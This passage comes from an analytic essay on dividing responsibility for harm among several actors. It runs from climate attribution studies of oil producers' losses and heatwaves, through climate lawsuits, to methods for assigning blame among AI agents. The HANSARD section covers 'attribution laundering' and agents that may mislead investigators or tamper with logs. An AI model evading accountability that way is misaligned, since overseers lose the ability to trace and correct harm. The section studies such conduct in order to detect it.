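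Because of these interactions, the researchers run two sets of emissions through all three links, one with the company's emissions and one without, and compare the resulting incomes, rather than multiplying the world's loss by the company's share of the warming. Like any leave-one-out figure, the result includes losses that also depended on everyone else's emissions.

Each link adds uncertainty, which the researchers represent with 1,001 versions of FaIR, the 80 climate model runs and 1,000 versions of the damage function. They also have 250 sets of regional income estimates, because many poor regions publish no figures and the researchers had to infer them from national income and the brightness of lights at night. They drew 10,000 random combinations and calculated the losses for each.

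| Company | Average loss (trillion dollars) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 | 0.85–3.64 |
| Gazprom | 2.00 | 0.83–3.55 |
| Chevron | 1.98 | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 | 0.77–3.43 |
| BP | 1.45 | 0.59–2.60 |

Chevron's emissions very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses. The true uncertainty is wider than this range because the random draws vary the parameters of one damage function but never use a different kind of function.

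Even with so many links, the five leave-one-out losses in the table add up to $9.4 trillion, close to the roughly $9 trillion found by removing all five companies at once. Each further percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 adds about $834 billion of losses. Other sharing rules might still give different answers, because this test only removes emitters from a world that is already warm. The Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley rule also use cooler worlds, in which the same emissions might have done less harm.

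The estimated loss from a company's emissions also depends on when it emitted. Saudi Aramco emitted 17 per cent more carbon dioxide than Chevron between 1920 and 2020, but its estimated loss is only about 4 per cent larger, because much of its carbon dioxide is recent and had less time to contribute to warming between 1991 and 2020. The estimate also depends on the year from which emissions are counted. An emitter responsible for 5 per cent of the world's emissions caused $4.2 trillion of losses if the count starts in 1850 and $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990. Starting in 1977, the year of ExxonMobil's first reported successful projection of global warming, gives $3.3 trillion.

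The two researchers had first built this kind of chain for countries, removing each of 174 in turn and using average annual temperature instead of the hottest days. They found that the United States, China, Russia, Brazil and India had together caused $6 trillion in income losses since 1990. In their damage function, warming helps cold economies and harms hot ones, so rich countries with high emissions had benefited themselves while harming poor countries with low emissions. A single worldwide figure for an emitter can hide this, because gains in one place offset losses in another.

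Lawsuits often concern one event instead of thirty years of losses. For these cases, Callahan and Mankin change the actual temperatures only in the year of the heatwave. The table gives their estimates of the losses due to Chevron.

| Heatwave | Average loss (billion dollars) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1998 | 1.9 | 0.31–4.68 |
| France, 2003 | 3.0 | 0.05–7.05 |
| Russia, 2010 | 2.8 | A gain of 0.99 to a loss of 7.69 |
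| United States, 2012 | 28.8 | 4–61 |

Relative to their averages, these ranges are much wider than the range for all losses since 1991, and the Russian one includes the possibility that Chevron's emissions did some good. This makes a precise bill for one heatwave hard to defend, though it may not defeat a claim, since some courts ask only whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. The damage function describes how regions respond on average, and any one region in a given year will depart from that average.

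### Heatwaves that warming made possible

Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, stopped one step earlier in the causal chain, at the heat itself, and covered many more events. They analysed 213 of the 226 heatwaves recorded between 2000 and 2023 in EM-DAT, an international disaster database, excluding those their statistical model didn't fit. The database covers regions unevenly, with only nine heatwaves from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean.

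For each heatwave, the researchers estimated how likely such heat was in the region that year, and how likely it would have been in the climate of 1850 to 1900. They used a bell-like curve of possible temperatures whose centre rises in step with global warming. The median heatwave of 2000 to 2009 had become about 20 times more likely, and the median heatwave of 2010 to 2019 about 200 times more likely. Warming had made 55 of the 213 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, and the researchers took this to mean that those 55 were virtually impossible before. The count of 55 is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 7 to 158.

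The study then divides the warming among 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement, including state-owned companies and whole states such as the former Soviet Union. It applies leave-one-out to each producer's carbon dioxide and methane emissions in OSCAR, a simple climate model. Together the producers account for 0.67 °C of the 1.30 °C of warming in 2023, and the 14 largest account for 0.33 °C.

Going from a producer's warming to its effect on a heatwave is harder, because the chance of extreme heat does not rise in a straight line. Quilcaille and colleagues therefore average leave-one-out and leave-one-in:

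producer's part = ½ × [P(everyone) − P(everyone but the producer)] + ½ × [P(only the producer) − P(nobody)]

where P is the chance of heat at least as extreme as the actual heatwave. This is the same shortcut that Wheatley tested for global warming. When the researchers added up all the parts, the sum agreed with the total chance, within its uncertainty, for every heatwave but one, which they dropped. Finally, they divided each producer's part by the chance in the old climate to find how many times more likely the producer had made the heatwave.

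By this measure, the former Soviet Union, the largest emitter, made 53 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. Elgaugol, a coal company and the smallest emitter of the 180, did so for 16. Quilcaille and colleagues conclude that any one of these producers' emissions would have been enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves that were otherwise virtually impossible.

The formula does not quite support that wording. Suppose a heatwave had a yearly chance of one in a billion in the old climate and has one in a hundred now, and that the chance rose with the cube of the warming, as damage in the lake rises with the cube of the waste. Removing a producer responsible for 1 per cent of the warming would lower today's chance from 1 per cent to 0.97 per cent, a drop about 300,000 times as large as the chance in the old climate. If that producer had been the only emitter, the chance would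 have risen from one in a billion to 11 in a billion, and the heatwave would still be virtually impossible. The average of the two measures makes the heatwave about 150,000 times more likely, almost entirely because of the leave-one-out half, which assumes that everyone else has already warmed the planet.

The chance of rare extremes tends to rise slowly at first and then steeply. If it had risen in a straight line instead, the same producer alone would have raised it to one in ten thousand, and the conclusion would hold. A count based on leave-one-in alone would directly test whether one producer's emissions were enough. The published counts are good evidence for the weaker claim that even a small producer has raised the chance of these heatwaves by far more than the whole chance that existed before.

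The counts also can't be added across producers, because the same heatwave can pass the mark of 10,000 for every one of them. If each of the 180 producers enabled at least 16 heatwaves, the counts add up to at least 2,880, although only 55 heatwaves would have been virtually impossible without climate change. Adding the counts would be like reporting three fish kills in the lake when three polluters contributed to the same one.

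The parts can be used to divide damages, even though the counts cannot. In the example, the producer that made the heatwave 150,000 times more likely also accounts for about 1.5 per cent of its present chance. Both figures describe the same 0.015 percentage points, the first relative to a chance of almost zero and the second relative to today's chance. A court dividing compensation among producers would need the 1.5 per cent figure.

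The degrees added to a heatwave are easier to divide among producers, because in this statistical model intensity rises linearly with global temperature. Climate change added a median of 1.68 °C to heatwaves between 2010 and 2019. The 14 largest producers account for 0.47 °C of that and the other 166 for 0.38 °C. These figures can be added to everyone else's contributions, and no producer appears to have caused the whole heatwave.

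### A threshold in the lake

Degrees are less helpful when the harm happens only beyond some limit. Suppose up to 9.5 units of waste leave the lake's fish unharmed, but anything more kills them all and causes damage of 100. The factory releases 6 units, the farm 3 and the AI plant 1, so the total of 10 is just over the limit.

| Actor | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-in | Shapley value | Aumann–Shapley rule |
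|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100 | 0 | 33.3 | 60 |
| Farm | 100 | 0 | 33.3 | 30 |
| AI plant | 100 | 0 | 33.3 | 10 |
| Sum | 300 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Removing any of the three keeps the lake under the limit, so leave-one-out assigns all the damage to each. No actor reaches the limit alone, so leave-one-in assigns nothing to anyone. The Shapley value again splits such a harm equally, because it needs all three. (The average that Quilcaille and colleagues use would give 50 each, or 150 in total.)

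The Aumann–Shapley formula uses marginal effects, which do not exist at a sudden jump. One can replace the jump with a steep ramp on which damage rises from 0 at 9.4 units to 100 at 9.6. On the ramp, damage rises at a rate of 500 per unit of waste, and elsewhere it does not change. As all three discharges grow together from zero, the total is on the ramp for 2 per cent of the path, so the average marginal effect is 0.02 × 500 = 10 per unit, which gives shares of 60, 30 and 10. A ramp half as wide would be twice as steep and cover half as much of the path, so the shares stay the same however steep the ramp becomes.

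Most of these figures depend heavily on exactly where the limit is. The table shows what the plant would get if the limit were lower and the fish still died.

| Limit (units of waste) | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-in | Shapley value | Aumann–Shapley rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 100 | 0 | 33.3 | 10 |
| 8.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 10 |

If a biologist revised the limit from 9.5 to 8.5, the plant's Shapley share would fall from a third of the damage to nothing, because the factory and the farm would exceed the new limit without it. If the biologist knew only that the limit lay between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, expected damage would rise in a straight line by 10 per unit of waste, and all four methods would assign the plant 10. Uncertainty about a threshold makes expected damage rise gradually instead of jumping, so an account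 based on expected damage is less sensitive to the choice of rule than one based on the actual limit.

The best argument for assigning the plant's AI agent the leave-one-out figure of 100 is that the agent could have saved every fish by holding back half a unit. If holding back costs 15 and nobody else acts, a penalty of 100 is enough to make the agent do it, while a penalty equal to its Aumann–Shapley share of 10 is again too small. This matters especially for software that can monitor the lake continuously and react before the limit is reached. But the farm and the factory could each have saved the fish too, so a newspaper that reported the agent as the cause of the whole loss would mislead its readers. The leave-one-out figure also drops to zero for everyone if the fish would die whichever actor was missing, as they would with a limit of 2.5 units.

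The leave-one-in figure of 0 fails as a record of the damage, because a thousand agents could together poison the lake while each had a figure of 0. An operator would still prefer it, and could point out that its agent's discharge is harmless in an otherwise clean lake. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to ban the plant as dangerous in itself.

The Shapley value's equal split ignores size, but there is a good reason for it. If the fish die only when all three actors take part, each actor is equally necessary, even though the factory releases more. But the split again depends on how the account lists the actors. If the plant runs its agent as two copies that release half a unit each, removing either copy would leave exactly 9.5 units, which the fish survive. All four actors are then necessary, and the plant's total rises from 33.3 to 50. With a thousand copies, the total falls to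 about 25, because the fish would still die if nearly half of the copies were removed.

The Aumann–Shapley share of 10 avoids both problems, since it depends neither on the number of copies nor on where the limit lies. Its weakness is that it charges the plant even when the fish would have died without the plant's waste. With a limit of 8.5, for example, the plant's share is still 10. But in that case some of the waste from the factory and the farm was also more than was needed to kill the fish, and there is no reason to treat the plant's unit as the surplus one just because the plant is small.

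That reply works only if the units are interchangeable. Suppose instead that the fish die only if the plant releases more than 0.5 units of warm water and the farm releases more than 2.4 units of fertiliser. The farm releases 3, so on the straight path it passes its limit at 80 per cent of full scale. If the plant releases 0.6 units, it passes its limit later, at 83 per cent, so the rule assigns all 100 to the plant. If the plant releases 1 unit, it passes its limit at 50 per cent, so the rule assigns all 100 to the farm. The plant can escape the entire charge by polluting more. The Shapley value assigns 50 to each in both cases and is clearly the better rule when a harm occurs only if several different things happen.

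### Objections to charging producers

Both studies attribute to a producer the emissions from making and burning its fuel, although drivers and power companies burned most of it. Quilcaille and colleagues note that choosing this accounting boundary does not rule out others. An account can assign a tonne of carbon dioxide to the oil company or to the driver, as long as it does not assign the full tonne to both.

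A harder version of this objection is that if Chevron had never sold any oil, its competitors would have sold more. If they had replaced half of it, removing Chevron would have avoided only about half as much warming, and the loss due to the company would be closer to $1 trillion than $2 trillion. Callahan and Mankin hold everything except the climate constant, including the oil trade. They leave open whether the company in their counterfactual never produced the fuel or produced it and then prevented or removed the emissions. The second reading answers the objection better, because competitors would have had no gap in the market to fill. But it changes the claim from harm the company did by selling oil to harm it did by not preventing or removing the emissions.

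The studies also leave out the benefits of fossil fuels, which have made much of the world rich. Callahan and Mankin reply that customers have paid the companies well for those benefits, and that a drug company that fails to warn of side effects can't excuse itself by pointing to the patients it cured. They add that the harm has fallen most heavily on the people who benefited least. This is persuasive when the claimant is a poor tropical region, but less so when the claimant has burned a lot of the fuel itself, and a court might reasonably reduce that claimant's compensation.

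The total also depends on the damage model. Callahan and Mankin count only the effect of the five hottest days on income, so they leave out floods, sea-level rise and any deaths that do not show up in income. High-latitude regions lose a little if the model lets emissions raise both the average temperature and the hottest days, but gain a little if it holds the average at its observed value. The researchers answer that anyone can replace one step of the analysis and keep the others. This is a strength because critics can test how much their preferred model would change the result. But each side in a lawsuit can also choose a damage model that suits it, much as the lake's polluters could each choose a starting date. A court would do better to ask for results from several models than to choose between two experts.

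Soot and sulphur raise a similar problem for the heatwave study, which leaves out such particles. Quilcaille and colleagues cite an estimate that these particles reduce the fossil fuel sector's contribution to warming by about 10 per cent. Dividing that reduction among companies is very difficult, because the amount emitted depends on where customers burn the fuel and whether they use filters.

### Proportional shares in court

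Under market-share liability, a claimant can ask each producer to pay in proportion to its contribution, without proving that any one company made the difference. If warming has tripled the risk of a flood, for example, it accounts for two thirds of the present risk, and each emitter would owe its share of two thirds of the damage. Callahan and Mankin warn that some jurisdictions have limited this approach and that courts may prefer "but for" causation.

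US states have tried to write proportional shares into law, so far with little success. Vermont passed the first such law, and New York followed in December 2024. New York wanted $75 billion from fossil fuel producers, based on each company's share of emissions from 2000 to 2024, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York’s Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026). Only companies responsible for more than a billion tons would have had to pay, as Drugmand (2026) explains in *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge struck the law down because it would in effect regulate emissions that come under the federal Clean Air Act. The court separately held that New York could not demand payment from foreign producers, which would have excluded companies such as Saudi Aramco, Holland & Knight (2026) report. The US Justice Department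 has also sued Vermont over its law. On 5 October 2026 the US Supreme Court heard a case in which the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, want Suncor and ExxonMobil to bear part of the cost of floods and wildfires. The court must decide whether local governments can bring such claims in state courts, according to Associated Press' *U.S. Supreme Court weighs local governments’ climate change lawsuits* (2026). Its decision, which had not come by early December, could determine whether more than two dozen similar cases go ahead, as Kusnetz (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*. These disputes concern who has the authority to make companies pay, so they don't settle whether a company's share of emissions is a sound measure of its share of the harm.

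## Dividing side effects between an AI agent and other actors

The companies in those lawsuits have emission records that go back a century or more. AI agents have no comparable records, so researchers who divide effects among them have worked mostly in simulations and small trials.

### How RECON divides blame among robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, developed a method called RECON for robots that do little or no harm alone but cause harm together. One warehouse robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor without trouble. If several do so at once, they block the corridor for the people who work there. RECON has five steps:

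1. Each robot plans its own task without knowing about side effects.
2. A central monitor works out which states the combined plans lead to and calculates a joint penalty for each. The penalty formula comes from the designers or from human feedback.
3. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, the monitor considers each robot in turn. It looks at other states that the robots could have reached and that differ only in harm-related features under this robot's control, such as the size of the shelf it carries. It subtracts the lowest penalty among these states from the actual penalty.
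4. The monitor rescales the results so that the robots' blame adds up to the joint penalty.
5. Each robot plans again and picks the plan with the least blame among those that still complete its task well.

Steps 3 and 4 closely resemble the rescaled leave-one-out method that some climate scientists use. But RECON compares what a robot did with the best it could have done, while these scientists compare a country's emissions with no emissions.

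The experiments need some form of rescaling because their penalty rises with the logarithm of the number of robots, on the assumption that an eleventh robot hardly makes a blocked corridor worse. If the penalty is ln(N + 1), ten robots together cause 2.40, but removing one saves only 0.095. The ten leave-one-out figures then add up to only 40 per cent of the harm. (A curve of this shape also gives a single robot at least a tenth of the penalty for ten, which fits poorly with the assumption that robots do almost no harm alone.)

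The exact formula for robot i in state s is

Bᵢ = R(s) × bᵢ / Σ bⱼ, with bᵢ = ½ × [ R* + ε + R(s) − Rᵢ ]

where R(s) is the joint penalty, Rᵢ is the lowest penalty that robot i could have brought about by acting differently, R* is the largest penalty possible in any state, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adding R* keeps the blame from turning negative, but it also pushes the robots' blame towards an equal split. The table applies the formula to the lake, where each actor's best alternative is to release nothing.

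| Actor | Leave-one-out, rescaled | RECON, if the worst possible damage is 100 | RECON, if the worst possible damage is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 50.2 | 39.8 | 34.3 |
| Farm | 35.2 | 34.1 | 33.4 |
| AI plant | 14.5 | 26.1 | 32.2 |

The plant's blame depends heavily on the worst possible damage, even though the actual waste and damage are the same in every column. If the worst possible damage is 100, a boating club whose choices don't affect the lake would also get blame of about 17.

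This flaw matters less for planning than for recording causes. A robot choosing a route only has to compare states with blame to states without it, so even a crude division of blame can steer it away from the corridor. But no one could defend a record that lists the boating club as a cause.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulations: underwater robots carrying chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots handling food near rubbish bins, and robots moving shelves in a warehouse. RECON reduced the penalty more than the alternatives, although only half the robots changed their plans. With 100 robots, the calculation took 4 minutes for the underwater task, 12 minutes for the warehouse and almost three and a half hours for the kitchen.

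They also ran two small wheeled robots on delivery tasks in a room whose layout made some harm unavoidable.

| Method | States that were harmful (%) |
|---|---|
| Ignoring side effects | 40.3 |
| Difference rewards | 38.9 |
| Rewards that mix a robot's own task with concern for others | 46.8 |
| RECON, extended version | 10.3 |

The gap between 39 and 10 per cent probably overstates the benefit of RECON's way of dividing blame. The extended version has a separate improvement, as it also learns to predict blame in situations that the first plans did not cover. The paper's printed formula for difference rewards also subtracts the highest penalty a robot could have caused, whereas RECON subtracts the lowest. This may be a misprint, but if the experiment used that formula, it compared each robot with its worst alternative, and the result is weak evidence about ordinary leave-one-out.

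### Credit and failure in teams of language models

Later work has mostly shifted from side effects to dividing a team's success or failure among language-model agents. Its findings are still relevant to side effects, because dividing either one requires knowing what would have happened without a given agent.

*Agents that Matter* compares four ways to measure an agent's effect on its team's results: removing the agent, asking a language model to predict the result of removing it, swapping the model behind it for another, and improving its instructions. The researchers tested these methods on teams of four to six agents doing planning, office work, document research and programming.

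The four approaches give different results because they measure different things. Removing an agent that coordinates the others can stop the whole team, so the coordinator gets much of the credit. Swapping its model keeps the role filled, and the credit spreads more evenly. In a simulated team of medical consultants, swapping the models behind three agents raised the team's score on ethics questions by 4 points without reducing its diagnostic accuracy, while removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. An operator considering switching an agent off needs the removal figure, and one planning to upgrade it needs the replacement figure.

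Asking a language model to predict whether a reduced team would succeed took little compute but was unreliable. On the planning tasks, 30 to 52 per cent of its predictions were wrong, mostly because it predicted success for teams that failed. More capable models were not consistently more accurate.

Leave-one-out, on the other hand, worked well for finding the agents that mattered most. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 to 0.82 with the Shapley rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement, and it used between a half and a twelfth of the computation of methods that test many groups. When the researchers changed the top-ranked agents first, the choice between these methods made little difference to the results. Some of the agreement comes from agents that a team can't do without, such as the only one that writes code, because any method will rank these highly. On the office tasks,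 where two agents had the same role and the second added nothing, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.50.

A ranking is enough to find a bottleneck, but recording harm also requires amounts. In the lake example, leave-one-out and leave-one-in rank the polluters in the same order, but one attributes 27.1 to the plant and the other attributes 0.1.

Some methods that use Shapley's name are closer to leave-one-out. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) starts from the Shapley formula but credits each worker agent with the drop in the team's score when only that agent is missing. The planner that directs the workers gets a multiple of the average of their positive credits. The planner's credit can therefore never be negative, however bad its plan, which would be a serious defect in a record of harm.

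Researchers can closely approximate true Shapley values in a simulation because they can rerun the whole simulation. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides extreme events in a simulated economy and financial market among the individual actions of language-model agents. In a test with four agents and five time steps, estimates from 1,000 random samples were very close to the exact values.

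Reruns are less trustworthy outside simulations. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that removing one agent changes the text that later agents read, which can change their responses and make the results unstable. Their method instead uses a single recorded run. A language model traces which pieces of information each agent introduced, passed on or combined. The method then finds the smallest groups of agents that could have supported each part of the final answer and calculates Shapley shares from those groups.

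With three agents answering medical questions, this method took 85.7 per cent fewer calls to the model than testing every group, and the two approaches ranked the agents fairly similarly. But the method starts from a list of what earns marks in the final output. To use it for side effects, someone would first have to list the harms, and a deleted file or a blocked corridor may leave no trace in the agents' text.

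*BLADE* (2026) looks for the one agent responsible for a failure, and the decisive step at which it went wrong, rather than dividing responsibility among several agents. This suits a programmer who wants to fix a single mistake. But according to *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems*, earlier methods of this kind had named the right agent in fewer than 55 per cent of cases on a standard benchmark. In the lake example, even a perfect method would have to pick one polluter for damage that three caused together.

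### Harm that no single agent was needed for

An operator could also escape blame by spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents, like the office agents with identical roles, so that removing any one of them changes nothing. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, call this attribution laundering and propose a record-keeping system that would expose it. They assume that agents may try to mislead their investigators and that someone may tamper with the logs, so independent recorders would capture every model call, tool use, message, memory change and delegated task.

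After an incident, investigators would replay the run with some agents suppressed, using the recorded settings and tool responses. If v(S) is the drop in the probability of the harm when the replay suppresses the group S, the "synergy residual" is

ρ = [ v(all agents) − Σ v(one agent) ] / v(all agents)

The residual is the gap between the whole harm and the sum of the agents' leave-one-out figures. The table lists it for three versions of the lake, using damage instead of probability. The total damage is 100 in each version.

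| Version of the lake | Sum of leave-one-out figures | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Damage rises with the cube of the waste | 186.4 | −0.86 |
| Damage rises with the square root of the waste | 58.2 | 0.42 |
| All the fish die above 2.5 units | 0 | 1 |

A residual near 1 means that the agents caused the harm together, although none of them was decisive. Sardianos and colleagues treat this as a finding in its own right, which a regulator could use against an operator who argues that no agent made a difference. They would publish the residual alongside Shapley shares, which assign all of the harm to individual agents.

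A residual near zero is harder to interpret. Suppose two agents cause two harms of 50 each. The first harm happens only if both agents act, and the second happens if either does. Suppressing one agent prevents the first harm but not the second, so each agent's leave-one-out figure is 50. The two figures add up to the total harm of 100, so the residual is zero, as if the agents had not interacted. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in mixed cases like this. They also warn that backup agents, which engineers add for reliability, look just like laundering.

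HANSARD is a design, not yet a working system. Its largest gap is that nobody knows when a replay is valid. A company that runs its own model can record the model's version and random seed. But if a company rents its model from another company, the model may change without notice, and a replay would then show how a different model behaves.

### When other actors react

When researchers remove one country's emissions from a climate model, they leave every other country's emissions unchanged. AI agents often respond to one another, so whoever replays events without one agent has to decide whether to let the others change their behavior in response.

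Suppose an AI agent also runs the factory and releases as much waste as a limit of 10 units for the whole lake allows. If the plant stops, the factory releases 7 units instead of 6 and the damage stays at 100. A replay that lets the factory respond gives the plant 0, while a replay that holds the factory at 6 units gives it 27.1. HANSARD provides for both kinds of replay. The first predicts what closing the plant would achieve, but the second is better for a record, because if both agents behaved this way, each could excuse its own waste by saying the other would have replaced it.

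Other agents' reactions sometimes account for much of an action's effect. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) separate the part of the effect that passes through other agents' later choices from the part that passes through the surroundings. They call the first part an agent-specific effect. In their main example, a simulated clinician works with an AI adviser to treat a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

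In one failed treatment, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10. Overriding it would have given the treatment an 82 per cent chance of success. To divide this effect, the researchers keep the original treatment at step 10 but let the clinician and the AI make the later choices they would have made after the override. This accounts for 46 per cent of the effect. The remaining 54 per cent comes from what the different treatment would have done to the patient's condition.

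They then use the Shapley value to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI, because the effects that pass through each separately did not add up to the combined effect. Over many simulated treatments, the gaps were as large as 95 per cent. The researchers suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's response should get only 73.5 per cent of the blame for following its recommendation. The other 26.5 per cent of the effect passes through the AI's later choices.

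The same idea would capture effects that a meter on the plant's outflow misses. Suppose the plant's agent releases its usual unit and also advises the farm that the lake can take more fertiliser, so the farm releases 3 units instead of 2. Without the agent, the lake would receive 8 units and the damage would be 51.2, so the agent's total effect is 48.8. Withdrawing the advice first would save 27.1, and then stopping the plant's own waste would save another 21.7. In the opposite order, stopping the waste would save 27.1 and withdrawing the advice 21.7. Triantafyllou and colleagues always start with the reactions, which is a choice of path just as in the ozone studies.

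An account that includes such reactions also has to avoid double counting. The farm's third unit is now both the farm's waste and a result of the agent's advice. For the shares to add up to 100, the account has to divide the damage from that unit between the farm and the agent.

These calculations also rest on assumptions about chance events, because an investigator has to work out what the same chance events would have led to after a different choice. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions often don't hold in real situations.

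In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) instead assume that an agent left out of a group does its best to prevent the harm. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have failed to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6.

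| Cars that do not brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The snow accounts for 0.12 whatever the cars do, and the Shapley value divides the other 0.88 into 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second. The first car gets more because braking would have been more likely to stop it. The Aumann–Shapley rule gives the same shares if each car's probability of not braking grows from 0 to 1, since the probability of a crash is then a simple product.

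This comparison holds capable agents to a higher standard. Suppose the plant has a filter that could have removed half a unit of its neighbours' waste. At best, the lake would have received 8.5 units, so the plant's leave-one-out figure rises from 27.1 to 38.6. The higher figure could be a reasonable measure of negligence, but it combines the harm from the plant's own waste with harm that the plant failed to prevent. Listing the two separately would be clearer.

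### Where AI researchers already use the Aumann–Shapley rule

The Aumann–Shapley formula is already common in AI research under another name. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that it is identical to integrated gradients, a well-known method for measuring how much each input contributed to a neural network's output. *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used integrated gradients to divide a team's expected reward among agents learning to work together.

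*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* comes closest to describing what many agents do together. The paper proposes its method for simulated societies of language-model agents, but its main test uses 1.67 million real accounts on the social network Bluesky. The data for each account include its reach (the logarithm of its number of followers), its posts on a topic and the replies it received. One of the paper's formulas combines the averages of these into a measure of how much attention the topic attracts, and the Aumann–Shapley rule divides that attention among the accounts. Because the formula is simple, the division takes less than ten milliseconds for a million accounts.

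On one topic, the most-followed 1 per cent of accounts got 3.7 per cent of the attention. When the researchers analysed only 100 accounts drawn from the most visible 5 per cent, the same top group's share rose to 11.3 per cent. A record that lists only prominent AI agents could mislead in the same way, by leaving out the combined effect of many minor agents.

The study also illustrates how the choice of scale affects the shares when a contribution has no natural amount. It measures reach as the logarithm of an account's follower count, so if the path starts from zero, an account with a million followers has only about a thousand at the halfway point. Using the follower count itself would change the path and the shares. Because reach counts as a contribution, an account that posted nothing on a topic can still get a share of the attention. The researchers add that a large share does not mean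 the account caused the outcome, so the shares alone would not support a record of harm, which needs a causal claim.

None of these studies divides damage done by an AI agent. Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no published system that uses the Aumann–Shapley rule to record or penalize an AI agent's side effects.

### Which side effects resemble emissions

The Aumann–Shapley rule works for emissions because they largely meet four conditions. Scientists trust the effect function, each actor's contribution can shrink smoothly, a contribution of zero has an obvious meaning, and removing one actor leaves the others' behaviour roughly unchanged. An AI agent's side effects may meet all of these conditions or none, depending on what the agent does.

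| Condition | Discharging waste | Drawing water | Writing code | Persuading people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted effect function | Usually | Usually | Only if tests reproduce the harm | No |
| Amount that can shrink smoothly | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Natural zero | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Others' behaviour stays fixed | Roughly | Less often | Often not | No |

An agent that discharges waste or draws water can use the same meters and ecological models as a human operator. Electricity, network capacity and time on shared computers are also amounts, so the rule can cover part of what an office assistant or a programming agent does.

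The fourth condition holds less well for water than for waste. Suppose the three actors draw water in the same amounts as they release waste, and the damage follows the same formula. If the plant drew one unit less, the farm might respond to the higher water level by drawing half a unit more. The damage would then fall by 14.3 instead of 27.1. The account keeper can still calculate the plant's figure with the farm's use held at the recorded level, as in HANSARD's second kind of replay, as long as nobody treats that figure as a forecast.

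Even good measurement leaves some doubt about how much each actor contributed. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proposes that uncertainty about what an agent did should never increase its blame. In the paper's simulations, dividing blame using a single best estimate of the agents' behaviour typically blamed an agent too much. One of its remedies is to assign each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence.

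If the plant's meter showed only that it released between 0.5 and 1.5 units, its Aumann–Shapley share would lie between 4.5 and 16.5, and the remedy would record 4.5. This protects the plant but leaves some of the damage unassigned. The three researchers also prove that any complete rule that treats equal agents equally and assigns zero to agents that contribute nothing will sometimes increase an agent's blame when that agent improves the group's result.

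Code rarely meets the second condition. A program with half of a change applied usually doesn't run, so the harm usually can't be measured along the straight path from no change to the full change. An investigator can instead treat each change as either included or left out, and calculate Shapley values by running the software with different combinations of changes. This works if a test reproduces the harm, as it may for a crash or a slow website. It works much less well for a security flaw that attackers discover months later, because the harm depends on what they then decide to do.

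The zero for code is also open to dispute. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose replacing an absent agent with a fixed baseline, either one that does nothing or a reference model that no longer learns. They have not tested the proposal, but the choice of baseline could greatly change the result. Suppose an outage costs 100 after an agent changes some software, and would have cost 40 if nobody had changed it or 90 if the reference model had. The cost attributed to the agent is then 60 with the do-nothing baseline and 10 with the reference model.

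Persuasion is the hardest case. Suppose the plant's agent writes to local residents to win support for a larger discharge permit. The messages are easy to count, but sending half as many would not necessarily have half the effect. The zero baseline could be silence, a neutral leaflet, or whatever the residents would have read instead. Persuasion works only through what other people do, so an account that holds their behaviour fixed assigns the agent no share, however many people it convinced.

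If the agent wrote to a randomly chosen half of the residents, the difference in support for the permit between the two halves would show the messages' average effect. But it would not show how to divide responsibility for the larger discharge among the agent, the residents it convinced and the officials who granted the permit.

The division also depends on how readily people defer to the agent. In the sepsis simulations of Triantafyllou and colleagues, the AI's share of the effect that came through later choices grew as the clinician trusted it more, and reached 100% when the clinician never overrode it. By the same measure, an agent the residents trusted completely would be responsible for everything they did on its advice. That seems fair if they had no way to check the advice, but too harsh on the agent if the lake's condition was public and they chose not to look.
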